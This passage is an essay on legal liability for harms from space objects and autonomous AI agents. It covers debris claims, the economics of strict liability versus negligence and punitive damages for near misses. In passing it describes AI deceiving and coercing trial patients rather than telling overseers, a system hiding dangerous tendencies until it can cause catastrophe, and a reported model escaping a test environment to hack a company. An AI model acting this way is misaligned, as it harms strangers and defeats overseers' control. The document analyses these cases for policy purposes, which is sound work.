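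The collision in February 2009 between an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, and the Russian Cosmos 2251 was far more destructive. It produced more than 2,200 new tracked fragments, according to Worthy's *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (2025). To win a claim, either government would have had to prove fault without an agreed standard of care for orbit. Neither made a formal claim. Schwartz and Berlin's argument about falling debris may help explain why. They argued that two countries that expose each other to roughly equal risks gain little from suing, because litigation is expensive and the losses even out over time. This reasoning applies much better to two large space powers than to a country with no satellites.

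On the ground, the obstacle is more often that the damage is small or its source is uncertain. Debris from a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket fell near Poznań in western Poland on 19 February 2025, and the Polish Space Agency identified the rocket the same day (AFP, *SpaceX debris enters atmosphere over Poland*, 2025). One farmer who found a crater in his field told a newspaper that compensation would be useful but that he did not know the legal process (TVP World, *Farmer threatens legal action against Musk's SpaceX*). According to Polskie Radio, a Polish minister told his lawyers to find everyone affected and establish what they needed, but said it was too early to tell whether the United States should pay the compensation. Poland's one-year period to present a claim under the Convention probably ended in February 2026.

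Worthy lists two other cases. A 500-kilogram ring fell on a village in Kenya in December 2024, and the Kenya Space Agency could say only that it was presumably part of a rocket. A large fragment found in Argentina in September 2025 carried a serial number that might belong to a Chinese rocket.

In October 2026 an 11-foot-wide metal object turned up in a Minnesota cornfield. MPR News' *Metallic object found in western Minnesota field* (2026) relays evidence that it came from a Chinese rocket launched in September. If the object did enough damage to justify a claim, the United States has until about October 2027 to make one.

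Debris from SpaceX's Starship has reached a Mexican beach where turtles nest. *Mexico challenges SpaceX airspace use as debris hits coast* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, reports that Mexico may seek to have the company's Texas launch site moved. A Claims Commission could not order that, because the Convention provides only for compensation.

### A house in Florida

Unlike Canada, a family in Naples, Florida, had to argue fault. In March 2021, mission controllers in Houston released a 2.6-tonne pallet of old batteries from the International Space Station, which NASA expected to burn up. Three years later, a 1.6-pound piece of metal went through the Otero family's roof and an upper floor while their son was in the next room.

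The Convention does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals. Worthy, the family's lawyer, first argued that the United States should compensate its citizens without proof of fault, as it would have to compensate foreigners. NASA initially maintained that the family could claim only under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence but not under strict liability.

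The lawyers therefore prepared a negligence case as well. They argued that NASA had miscalculated what would survive re-entry, released the pallet at the wrong time and failed to warn the public. They also relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that some accidents imply negligence by their nature. Courts have applied it to parts falling off aircraft.

Worthy acknowledges that this claim would have been hard to win. There was no agreed standard of care for disposing of such an object, and "arguably, NASA is the standard". NASA could also have claimed immunity for a policy decision within its discretion. It settled in November 2024 without admitting fault, and Worthy thinks it did so more from fear of bad publicity than because of the law.

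NASA paid $44,151.22, of which $30,000 went to the family and the rest to their insurer for repairs. Together they had asked for about $98,600, so they recovered 45 per cent of their claim under a fault rule, compared with Canada's 50 per cent under absolute liability. Two settlements are far too few to compare the rules, but the small difference between them does not suggest that absolute liability produces a larger share of the claim.

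Absolute liability did shorten the argument, because Canada had no need to prove fault. Proving it would have meant finding out why a reactor designed to disintegrate had not done so, and nearly all the evidence was in Moscow. The two governments could instead argue about which costs counted and how much the Soviet Union should pay.

### Denied origin, mass harm and deterrence

The debris in Canada's claim was unusually easy to trace, and the Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own. Later victims may have less evidence. After a Starship exploded over the Caribbean in 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration refused to release information that would show where debris fell, according to *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026). SpaceX used tourists' videos to help track the pieces. The problem is worse in orbit, where millions of fragments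 have not been traced to an owner, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Limits of Liability* (2026). An AI agent that causes harm may also leave no evidence of its origin as clear as Cyrillic lettering on debris.

The Convention has also never been applied to a disaster. The only claim was for C$6 million, which any spacefaring government could pay, yet the Soviet Union still bargained over it. We can only guess whether a state would honour its unlimited liability for a crash that killed thousands.

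There is even less evidence on whether absolute liability makes launching States more careful. The United States would have been absolutely liable if the battery pallet had hit anyone abroad, but it still let the pallet fall uncontrolled. A separate mission to retrieve it would have cost much more. Worthy concludes that harm on the ground is too rare to deter anyone from space operations, and cites an estimate that an individual's risk of injury is below one in a trillion.

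That does not mean the rule failed. A launching State that expects to pay very little in damages has little reason to buy an expensive precaution, even if it is certain to be liable for any damage it causes. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare how the same operators behave under absolute liability and under a fault rule, and there is no clean comparison in the history of spaceflight.

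## How liability rules change what developers spend on safety

Economists have a well-developed theory of how liability affects care, and some evidence from industries other than spaceflight. The theory starts from a simple model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. A company whose activity could harm strangers spends x on care. The more it spends, the lower the chance of an accident, p(x), although each further dollar achieves less than the one before. An accident does harm H. Society bears both the cost of care and the expected harm, so the best level of spending is the one that minimises

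x + p(x)H.

At that level the last dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or p′(x)H = −1.

In this example with invented numbers, a frontier AI developer is about to release an agent that could, acting on its own, do $10 billion of damage to strangers. The developer can choose among four levels of safety spending. The tables give amounts in millions of dollars.

| Safety spending | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
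|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 200 | 200 |
| 30 | 1% | 100 | 130 |
| 70 | 0.5% | 50 | 120 |
| 120 | 0.4% | 40 | 160 |

The developer should spend $70 million. That leaves a 1-in-200 chance of disaster, but the next $50 million would prevent only $10 million of expected harm.

The American judge Learned Hand proposed a similar test in 1947, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the loss (L). Economists apply the test to one step of spending at a time. A developer that stops at $30 million fails, because spending another $40 million would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but one that stops at $70 million passes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that scholars dispute this definition. The paper also warns against applying it one-sidedly, with developers claiming to predict the benefits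 of their systems accurately while their lawyers argue that nobody could have predicted the harm.

### Why both rules can lead to the same spending

Under strict liability, the developer pays for its safety work and for any accident. Its costs then equal society's, so it spends $70 million on safety.

Suppose that under a negligence rule, courts set the standard of due care at $70 million. A developer that meets the standard owes nothing after an accident. One that spends only $30 million saves $40 million but expects to pay $100 million in damages. Developers therefore spend $70 million under negligence as well. The economist John Brown proved this result in 1973, and according to Shavell it holds for many kinds of precaution at once.

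One of Weil's arguments for strict liability is that it induces optimal precautions, whereas negligence induces only reasonable ones. In the basic model of liability these are the same, because courts define reasonable care as the optimal amount. Weil's argument therefore depends on courts setting the standard too low, which Weil expects because they will look only at established safety practices.

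Negligence does ask more of a court, which must work out how much care was worth taking and how much the developer took.

### Care that a court cannot see

Suppose courts can verify safety spending only up to $30 million. They can check that the developer ran the standard tests and hired outsiders to attack the model, but not whether its engineers followed up odd results or gave the work to their best people. The standard of due care is then $30 million in practice, and a developer that meets it has no reason to spend more. Expected harm doubles from $50 million to $100 million, and the victims bear all of it. Under strict liability, the developer would still spend $70 million, because it pays for accidents whether or not a court can verify what it did to prevent them.

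Shavell illustrates the problem with a driver who should check the rear-view mirror often, when no court can tell afterwards whether the driver did. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives an AI version. A developer performs all the usual training and testing, but someone bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a massive internet scam. Weil thinks the developer would probably not be liable for negligence, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

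The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives some reason to expect this difficulty, since harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and companies do not fully disclose how they manage risk. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, so a court would know more than the public. But the court would still need experts to say what a better safety programme would have achieved.

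Now suppose that courts can verify everything in principle, but only one in four suits against a careless developer succeeds. The victims might lack the money to sue, or fail to prove carelessness to a jury. A developer that spends nothing on safety now expects to pay $50 million in damages instead of $200 million. That is less than the $70 million it could spend on care, and less than the $55 million total it would face if it spent $30 million, so it spends nothing. Spending $70 million would become the cheapest choice only if more than 40 per cent of suits succeeded.

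Developers' incentive to take care depends on the share of careless developers who pay damages, rather than the share of plaintiffs who win. Shavell cites Farber and White (1991), who found evidence that many patients drop malpractice suits on learning that the doctor was probably not negligent. These dropped suits lower the plaintiffs' success rate but don't weaken doctors' incentive to take care.

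Small errors by courts can even lead developers to spend too much on safety. Suppose the developer spends $70 million but still faces a one-in-ten chance that a court will wrongly find it careless after an accident. It expects to pay $5 million in damages, so it would spend up to that amount on extra tests or paperwork that removed that risk. Only part of that money would make the agent safer, because some of it would just make the developer's records look better in court.

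If three victims in four never discover which company's agent injured them, the developer spends nothing even under strict liability.

### A developer that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a judgment-proof injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. The same applies to a large company that could cause a catastrophe with damages far exceeding its assets. The table shows the expected combined spending on safety and damages for a hypothetical developer that can pay only $5 billion of $10 billion in damages.

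| Safety spending | Strict liability, can pay in full | Strict liability, can pay $5 billion | Negligence with due care at 70, can pay $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 30 | 130 | **80** | 80 |
| 70 | **120** | 95 | **70** |
| 120 | 160 | 140 | 120 |

Under strict liability, the developer now spends $30 million, because the next $40 million of safety work would save it only $25 million in expected damages. Victims would bear the rest of the harm. Under negligence, it still spends $70 million, because meeting the standard frees it from all damages. With these numbers, the developer must be able to pay more than $8 billion for strict liability to produce the right spending, but only $4 billion for negligence to do so.

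Shavell proves in general that as an injurer's assets shrink, care falls below the right level sooner under strict liability than under negligence, and that an injurer with very little takes no care under either rule. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) attributes one complication to the economist Randolph Beard. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so bankruptcy partly subsidises care. The subsidy is tiny for rare catastrophes, and in the example it covers half a per cent of the $70 million.

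Negligence gives a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause more reason to spend on safety than strict liability does, but only if courts catch enough carelessness. The developer with $5 billion would keep spending $70 million only if more than 80 per cent of suits against a careless defendant succeeded. Below 60 per cent it would spend nothing, compared with $30 million under strict liability if victims can trace the harm. Strict liability therefore looks better for accidents that a developer can pay for but that are hard to blame on a particular mistake. For a catastrophe whose damages exceed the company's assets, a clear standard of care gives the company more reason to be careful, and a regulator could enforce the same standard before a catastrophe happens.

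Courts, as well as a company's assets, can limit what it expects to pay. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes restrict liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. A developer that counts on this would behave as if it had fewer assets.

Optimism about risk has the same effect as limited assets. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests that the most successful AI developers will often be the ones that most underestimate the risks. If the developer in the example can pay in full but believes every accident is half as likely as it really is, strict liability again leads it to spend $30 million, just as if it had only $5 billion. A court that used better estimates to set due care at $70 million would correct for this, although it is not obvious that a court's estimates would be better.

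Trout also argues that making a developer liable for much more than about $200 billion would probably reduce its activity without increasing its care, because at some point more liability stops increasing spending on safety against extreme risks. The invented numbers follow this pattern because the last $50 million of safety work achieves so little. If the harm were $40 billion and the developer could pay it all, it would still spend $70 million on safety, but its expected damages would rise from $50 million to $200 million. The $200 billion figure is a guess, and it would rise if a breakthrough in safety research made further spending worthwhile.

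### Whether to release the agent at all

Liability affects both how much developers spend on safety and whether they carry on the activity. Absolute and fault liability affect the second decision differently, even when courts make no mistakes.

Suppose releasing the agent is worth $100 million to the developer before safety costs and damages. Under negligence, a careful developer pays $70 million for safety, owes nothing for accidents, and releases the agent for a profit of $30 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $50 million in damages, which brings its total cost to $120 million, so it does not release the agent. If nobody else benefits from the release, strict liability gives the better result, because the release would cost society $20 million more than it was worth.

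*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) compared the two rules in these terms, and Shavell's later survey extends the point to prices. If the agent had a million customers, each would have to pay at least $70 under negligence and $120 under strict liability. The higher price would discourage customers who valued the agent at less than the full cost of using it, including the harm to strangers.

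A court could in theory solve this by asking whether a careful company should have released the product, but Shavell suggests courts would struggle to determine how much of an activity is worth having.

The argument for strict liability weakens if the release benefits people who do not pay for it. Suppose other companies learn $50 million worth of useful techniques from the agent. The release is now worth $150 million to society and costs $120 million, but under strict liability the developer still holds it back. Weil replies that if the benefits of faster AI development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for both. That is convincing for benefits that customers pay for, but it doesn't cover knowledge that competitors get for free.

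Strict liability also stops being better than negligence at discouraging releases when the developer cannot pay for the harm. If the developer has only $5 billion, it expects to pay $80 million in total under strict liability, so it releases the agent after spending only $30 million on safety. It would also have released the agent under negligence, but the agent would have been half as likely to cause the accident.

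Liability rules also affect how much care victims take. In Shavell's model, a victim who is certain of full compensation has no reason to take care. Strict liability can restore that reason by allowing a defence of contributory negligence, which leaves a careless victim to bear the loss. Absolute liability removes the defence. This matters little when a satellite falls on a farm, since the farmer could not have prevented the damage, but it could matter more when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers through a flaw that the company should have fixed months before. In practice, few victims expect full compensation or would risk a lasting injury to get it, so the effect is likely to be strongest for purely financial losses.

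### Punitive damages for near misses

Ordinary damages cannot deter a harm so large that nobody could pay for it or no court would be left to order payment. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, meaning money beyond the victim's loss, usually to punish outrageous conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes using them to collect for such risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would award them when an AI system does a smaller harm that shows it could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe.

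Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it cannot recruit enough patients honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part instead of telling its human overseers. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. The system's conduct shows, without causing a catastrophe, that it will manipulate people to reach its goal. A more capable system might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more damage. Weil would make the company pay for that risk as well as for the patients' injuries.

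The total would equal the expected value of the harm that nobody could collect for, judged by what the company knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system. If deployment created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the company would owe a millionth of the value of human extinction. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

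S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the total expected harm that courts could not compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the expected total of the losses that courts could compensate. E_P measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only a tenth. E_A is the average of this measure over all compensable injuries.

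The proposal works well in the running example, where each catastrophe leaves $5 billion of harm unpaid. Suppose that near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes and that the same precautions prevent both. A court could then award $500 million in punitive damages for each near miss. If the developer spends $30 million on safety, it has a 10 per cent chance of a near miss and expects to pay $50 million in punitive damages. If it spends $70 million, the chance falls to 5 per cent and the expected punitive damages fall to $25 million. With these damages included, its total expected costs at each level of spending are the same as those of a developer that can pay in full, so it again spends $70 million.

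How much harm punitive damages can cover depends on how common near misses are. As Weil acknowledges, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If there are only ten, the limit is ten times that sum, which is too little for the most extreme risks, such as extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to $80 billion in expected harm. The developer in the example has $5 billion, so halving the risk would still leave it owing eight times what it has. The threat of bankruptcy might stop the release, but a developer that went ahead would have no financial reason to halve the risk.

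A developer might also prevent the near misses and leave the larger danger in place. Weil designed the formula so that precautions against small harms alone do not lower the expected punitive damages. But a developer that eliminated all compensable harms would avoid those damages, because nobody would be left to sue. A system that behaves well until it can succeed in causing a catastrophe would produce the same result without any effort by its developer. This is a serious weakness, because Weil's own account of the clinical trial treats the patient, deceptive system as the more dangerous kind. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring official approval before release, as for new drugs.

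Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that punitive damages for a risk that never materialised would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional guarantee of due process. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and a $500 million award for a near miss that did $10 million of damage would be fifty times the compensation. Trout also expects courts' estimates of the risk to vary so widely that companies might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on safety.

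Weil anticipates part of this and suggests that courts could use tests of what a model can do and tends to do. Such tests might show which of two models is riskier, but the formula requires a probability. If one expert witness puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million and another at one in a thousand, the resulting awards would differ a thousandfold. Trout would instead charge developers a fee before each large training run, based on a survey of experts. The estimates behind the fee would be just as uncertain, but it would not depend on a near miss happening first. Weil was still advancing his proposal in February 2026, when a talk notice from Harvard College (2026) listed it alongside strict liability and insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

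### Passing liability along the supply chain

In practice a developer sells access to its AI model and other companies build products on it, whereas the analysis so far has assumed that a single developer makes every decision. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one provider supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its AI model as a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each business over the access fee. The businesses choose their own safety spending before they compete for customers.

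In the basic version only the agencies pay for accidents. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it shares the gain with them through bargaining, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole.

Tsoy then makes the provider liable too. The effect on safety spending depends on the profit margin that the technology makes possible, multiplied by the cost of avoidable accidents, meaning those that more safety training would prevent. Suppose, in invented units, that the margin is 50 and avoidable accidents cost 1, for a product of 50. If new liability adds 0.2 in avoidable costs and 2 in unavoidable ones, the product rises to 48 × 1.2, or about 58, and safety spending rises. If it adds 0.1 in avoidable costs and 10 in unavoidable ones, the product falls to 40 × 1.1, or 44, and spending falls.

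When developers must pay for accidents that nobody can prevent, the damages work like a tax. They shrink the business, which reduces the return on making the product safer. Lower safety spending does not necessarily cause more harm, because a smaller business also has fewer accidents.

If the legislature only divides existing liability between the provider and the agencies, the provider's access fee changes but everyone's profits and safety spending stay the same. Suppose the agencies expect to pay $10 in damages for each customer, and a new law moves $6 of that to the provider. The provider then charges the agencies $6 more per customer for access.

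This result suggests that naming a defendant in law does not by itself settle who bears the cost. But Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that the provider can bargain over each agency's safety spending as well as the fee, and that whoever is liable can pay. If the liable party cannot pay in full, the choice of defendant can matter a great deal. Suppose that a single deployer uses the agent whose accident would cause $10 billion in harm, that the deployer alone is liable, and that it can pay only $100 million. Reducing the chance of the accident from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent saves the deployer $500,000 in expected damages, so it will offer at most that much more for a safer model. The developer would have to spend $40 million to provide one. If the developer were liable and could pay in full, the same improvement would save it $50 million, which is more than the improvement would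 cost.

Deployers can also be judgment-proof when the harm is spread too thinly for anyone to sue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models many deployers who each decide how carefully to check what their AI systems do. As the share of the harm they must pay for approaches zero, so does their checking. Each deployer's checking also produces tools and knowledge that help the others, but the deployer earns nothing for this benefit. Weil accepts, for much the same reason, that liability alone will not produce enough safety research.

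*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that when several parties could each reduce a harm, any party not exposed to liability will invest too little in preventing it. At present, according to the book, a human supervisor who approves an agent's last step may be liable while the designer of the memory system that caused the error is not. Contracts can correct this among companies that deal with each other, but not for someone who has no contract with them.

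In Shavell's model, customers who can see how risky each company's product is will pay less for a dangerous one, so companies take the right amount of care even without liability. If customers know only the average risk, a company gains nothing from being safer than its rivals, so liability is needed to make it take enough care. Buyers of AI services are probably closer to the second case, since few of them can test a model for rare failures.

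### What companies did when their liability changed

The best evidence that liability affects care comes from pollution. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company is not ordinarily liable for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Only some federal appeals courts had previously made it easier to hold parents liable, so the decision gave new protection to only some companies. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared changes in emissions at the plants of newly protected companies with changes at other plants. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups alike, such as a recession.

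Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent at subsidiaries whose parents gained protection from liability. The plants invested less in reducing pollution and did not produce more. Sussman (2019), in a *Discussion* of an earlier version of the study, reported that production-related pollution control fell by 15 to 17 per cent. The increase in emissions came mainly from less solvent subsidiaries, according to slides by Akey and Appel. The judgment-proof model predicts this, because a subsidiary that can pay for its own clean-up has the same reason to take care whether or not its parent is liable.

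Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied a 2001 Texas law that required oil and gas companies to buy insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Boomhower compared small drillers, which could previously escape large claims through bankruptcy, with large ones. Among small companies, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, but some high-cost drilling, which may not have been worth its cost to society, stopped. The law therefore affected both how carefully companies drilled and how much they drilled, but insurers also priced the drillers' risk, so liability alone does not explain the effect.

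A much larger number comes from weaker evidence. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research linking each added layer of corporate hierarchy to a 39 per cent increase in toxic emissions. Companies with more layers may differ in many other ways, including what they make, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if a company added a subsidiary.

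The evidence on consumer products is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that greater liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and that its effect on innovation can reverse as liability grows. The weaker results for products fit the theory, since market pressure already gives customers some protection. Strangers harmed by an AI agent are more like the neighbours of a polluting plant than like customers, so pollution is the closer comparison.

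The pollution studies support only a limited conclusion about AI. They show that companies spend less on preventing harm to strangers when someone else will bear the cost, and AI developers have the same incentive. But pollution happens every year, regulators measure it, and a plant manager can buy equipment with a known effect. Nobody knows how much an additional $40 million of safety work would reduce the chance that an AI agent causes a catastrophe. A developer that cannot estimate this may respond to liability by hiring lawyers or delaying a release instead of improving the model.

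Neither study compares strict liability with negligence, because the standard of liability stayed the same in both. The Supreme Court changed who pays for a clean-up, and Texas changed whether companies could pay. The results therefore support the judgment-proof part of the theory much better than the claim that strict liability produces more care than negligence. They also suggest that a new liability rule for AI would change the behaviour of thinly funded deployers and application builders only if it came with a way to make them pay.

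American states could provide a better test if they adopt different liability rules for AI at different times. Researchers could then repeat Akey and Appel's comparison for harms common enough to measure, such as unauthorised payments or break-ins by AI agents. The comparison would not work for a catastrophe expected once in 200 releases.

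## Proving negligence when an AI system acted on its own

Negligence liability makes developers careful only if victims can prove carelessness often enough. In the earlier example, a developer that could pay damages in full spent the right amount on safety only if more than 40 per cent of suits against careless developers succeeded. Negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026). The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if judges see AI as socially useful.

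Suppose, then, that the clinic patient whose appointment an AI agent cancelled sues the model's developer for negligence.

### Duty and breach

Duty is the easiest element to prove because the patient suffered a physical injury. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, notes that defendants in most negligence cases do not contest it. A developer might still argue that it owed no duty to a stranger it could not have foreseen when it released the model, and some courts might agree.

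Breach, meaning a lack of reasonable care, is harder to prove, although the model's opacity matters less than one might expect. Nobody can find the reason for the cancellation in a neural network's billions of numbers, but the patient doesn't have to explain it. Ramakrishnan points to lawsuits over car design, in which courts examine the manufacturer's policies, its decision to release the car and the overall fatality rate. Courts also don't need to know what went on in an employee's brain to decide whether the employer trained its staff properly.

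The bigger difficulty is that nobody has settled what counts as reasonable care in building an AI agent. According to Choi, a court would expect a developer to know the commonly used techniques but not to adopt cutting-edge research. Long efforts to define reasonable practice for ordinary software have failed. The AI Risk Management Framework, the US government's voluntary guide for AI, acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods".

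A court could instead compare the system's error rate with that of careful humans. This might work for software that diagnoses one illness, but Ramakrishnan points out that it stops working once most doctors use the same software. The software then matches the professional average however often it is wrong. An agent that books gym classes and also writes code has no obvious comparison group.

The patient may also struggle to find an expert witness. Many of the best-qualified people work or have worked for AI companies, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many former employees still have a financial stake in those companies. Independent testing organisations depend on the same companies for access to their models.

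Choi suggests borrowing the customary care standard that courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A professional breaches it only by departing from established practice, and a minority school of thought counts as established practice. This would suit a young field in which competent people disagree, and it would make AI experts explain their industry's customs in court. But it would also let the industry set its own standard. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A few competing AI developers could easily all skip the same cheap precaution, so the tugboat rule protects third parties better than customary care does.

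### Cause and foreseeability

The patient has to prove that the cancellation caused the injury, which the booking records and a doctor's evidence might establish. The patient must also prove that the developer's carelessness caused the cancellation. Suppose the developer skipped a test that a reasonable company would have run, and the test had a 40 per cent chance of revealing that the agent tampers with other people's bookings. A 40 per cent chance falls short of the civil standard of proof, so the patient loses even though the developer was careless. Weil cites this difficulty as a reason for strict liability, under which the patient would only have to prove that the cancellation caused the injury.

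Ramakrishnan replies that American courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. When a manufacturer has failed to warn of a danger, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a judge or jury may find that the negligence caused it. A 1962 decision went further. A sailor fell overboard, and the crew did not miss him until more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain made no attempt to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages.

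These precedents give the patient a reasonable chance of proving causation. But judges have a lot of discretion in applying them and are most lenient when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a patient who struggles to prove breach will probably struggle to prove causation too.

Autonomy makes foreseeability harder to prove. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy vast amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, and the developer can say that it built a general-purpose tool. Each additional layer of agents makes the human choices look more remote from the harm.

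Courts can already partly resolve the question of foreseeability, because the defendant need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact accident. Choi finds it unpersuasive for a developer to blame the model as an independent actor, since the developer released a volatile system without proper controls. The developer has a better argument if somebody else retrained the model and substantially changed its behaviour. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. California has also barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence. The patient's suit will therefore probably depend mainly on whether the defendant breached its duty of care.

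### Financial loss and stolen data

The patient would have a much weaker claim if the agent had taken only money, for example by defrauding the patient to keep its user's online business profitable. American courts would probably dismiss a negligence claim against the developer, however careless the developer had been, because people generally owe strangers no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss. In the classic case, *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. The lender recovered nothing in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. Wages lost because of a physical injury, however, are generally recoverable.

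Choi explains that financial losses spread widely and are hard to measure, so judges fear unlimited liability and prefer to leave such losses to contracts. That is reasonable between businesses that deal with each other, but a stranger defrauded by an AI agent never had a chance to negotiate a contract.

Choi describes data-breach suits as a notable exception to the rule on financial loss, but courts still dismiss many privacy claims because they consider the harm too speculative. An intrusion that damages nothing is harder to sue over. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ramakrishnan discusses a hypothetical model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, but forces the company to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Tort law would not currently compensate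 the company for that expense.

Ramakrishnan would fill these gaps by giving developers a new duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. New York's highest court accepted a comparable claim in 2023, when it let the victim of a fraud sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible. Ramakrishnan rejects broader duties because they would cover too much. If developers had to avoid causing any severe emotional distress, for example, users could sue over the retirement of a model they had grown attached to.

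This proposal keeps the fault requirement, since the victim must still prove that the developer was careless. It would help victims of fraud and hacking more than victims of honest mistakes. For example, if an agent loses someone's savings in a foolish trade, the same trade would not be a crime if a human broker made it.

### The case for keeping fault

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule partly because it covers many situations. Product liability generally applies to things that companies sell or distribute, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, as happened to Hugging Face, or after somebody steals it. Negligence also lets a company's lawyers argue for safety by telling management that better testing might save the company from a ruinous judgment. Under strict liability, that would not be true if the harm exceeded everything the company owned.

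Weil's claim that negligence cannot reach the decision to build or release a system is too strong as a statement of law. Ramakrishnan disagrees with it and cites a 1951 remark by Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. But a drug that nobody should take is an extreme case, and judges sometimes refuse to let a jury decide whether an activity was worthwhile. They would find it much harder to condemn a useful agent with a 1-in-200 chance of causing a disaster.

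Choi prefers fault liability for a different reason. It puts scrutiny on the people who build AI systems. When the law focuses on the technology, engineers can dissociate themselves from the harm it does, whereas a negligence trial would examine how carefully they designed, tested and maintained the system. Choi also argues that strict liability improves safety only if developers know of affordable ways to prevent the harm. Otherwise it just penalises them for releasing the system, although Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release would want that.

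A negligence trial depends heavily on internal records, which gives companies a reason not to create them. Ramakrishnan concedes that a test revealing a danger can later help a victim prove causation and win punitive damages. Strict liability would not solve this, because the same test result would still hurt the company's case. Suppose a developer must choose between publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and selling access through a service that logs what users do. Publishing is riskier, but victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker used the published model, so the developer has a reason to publish under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, however, a court could also hold that publishing the weights was careless.

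### Making carelessness easier to prove

The simplest solution is to let a court infer fault from the accident itself. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably find fault without access to the vehicle's data. *Res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that the Otero family's lawyers relied on against NASA, already permits such inferences. One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, which is hard to meet when a developer, an application builder and a user all influence an agent. A more flexible version requires only that the accident be of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position.

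Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, a jury could infer that the developer was careless, without expert evidence, if the patient showed that the agent had malfunctioned. A court could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. It could also include behaviour that violates clear safety expectations or the developer's intentions for the model. Cancelling a stranger's medical appointment would probably qualify under any of these definitions.

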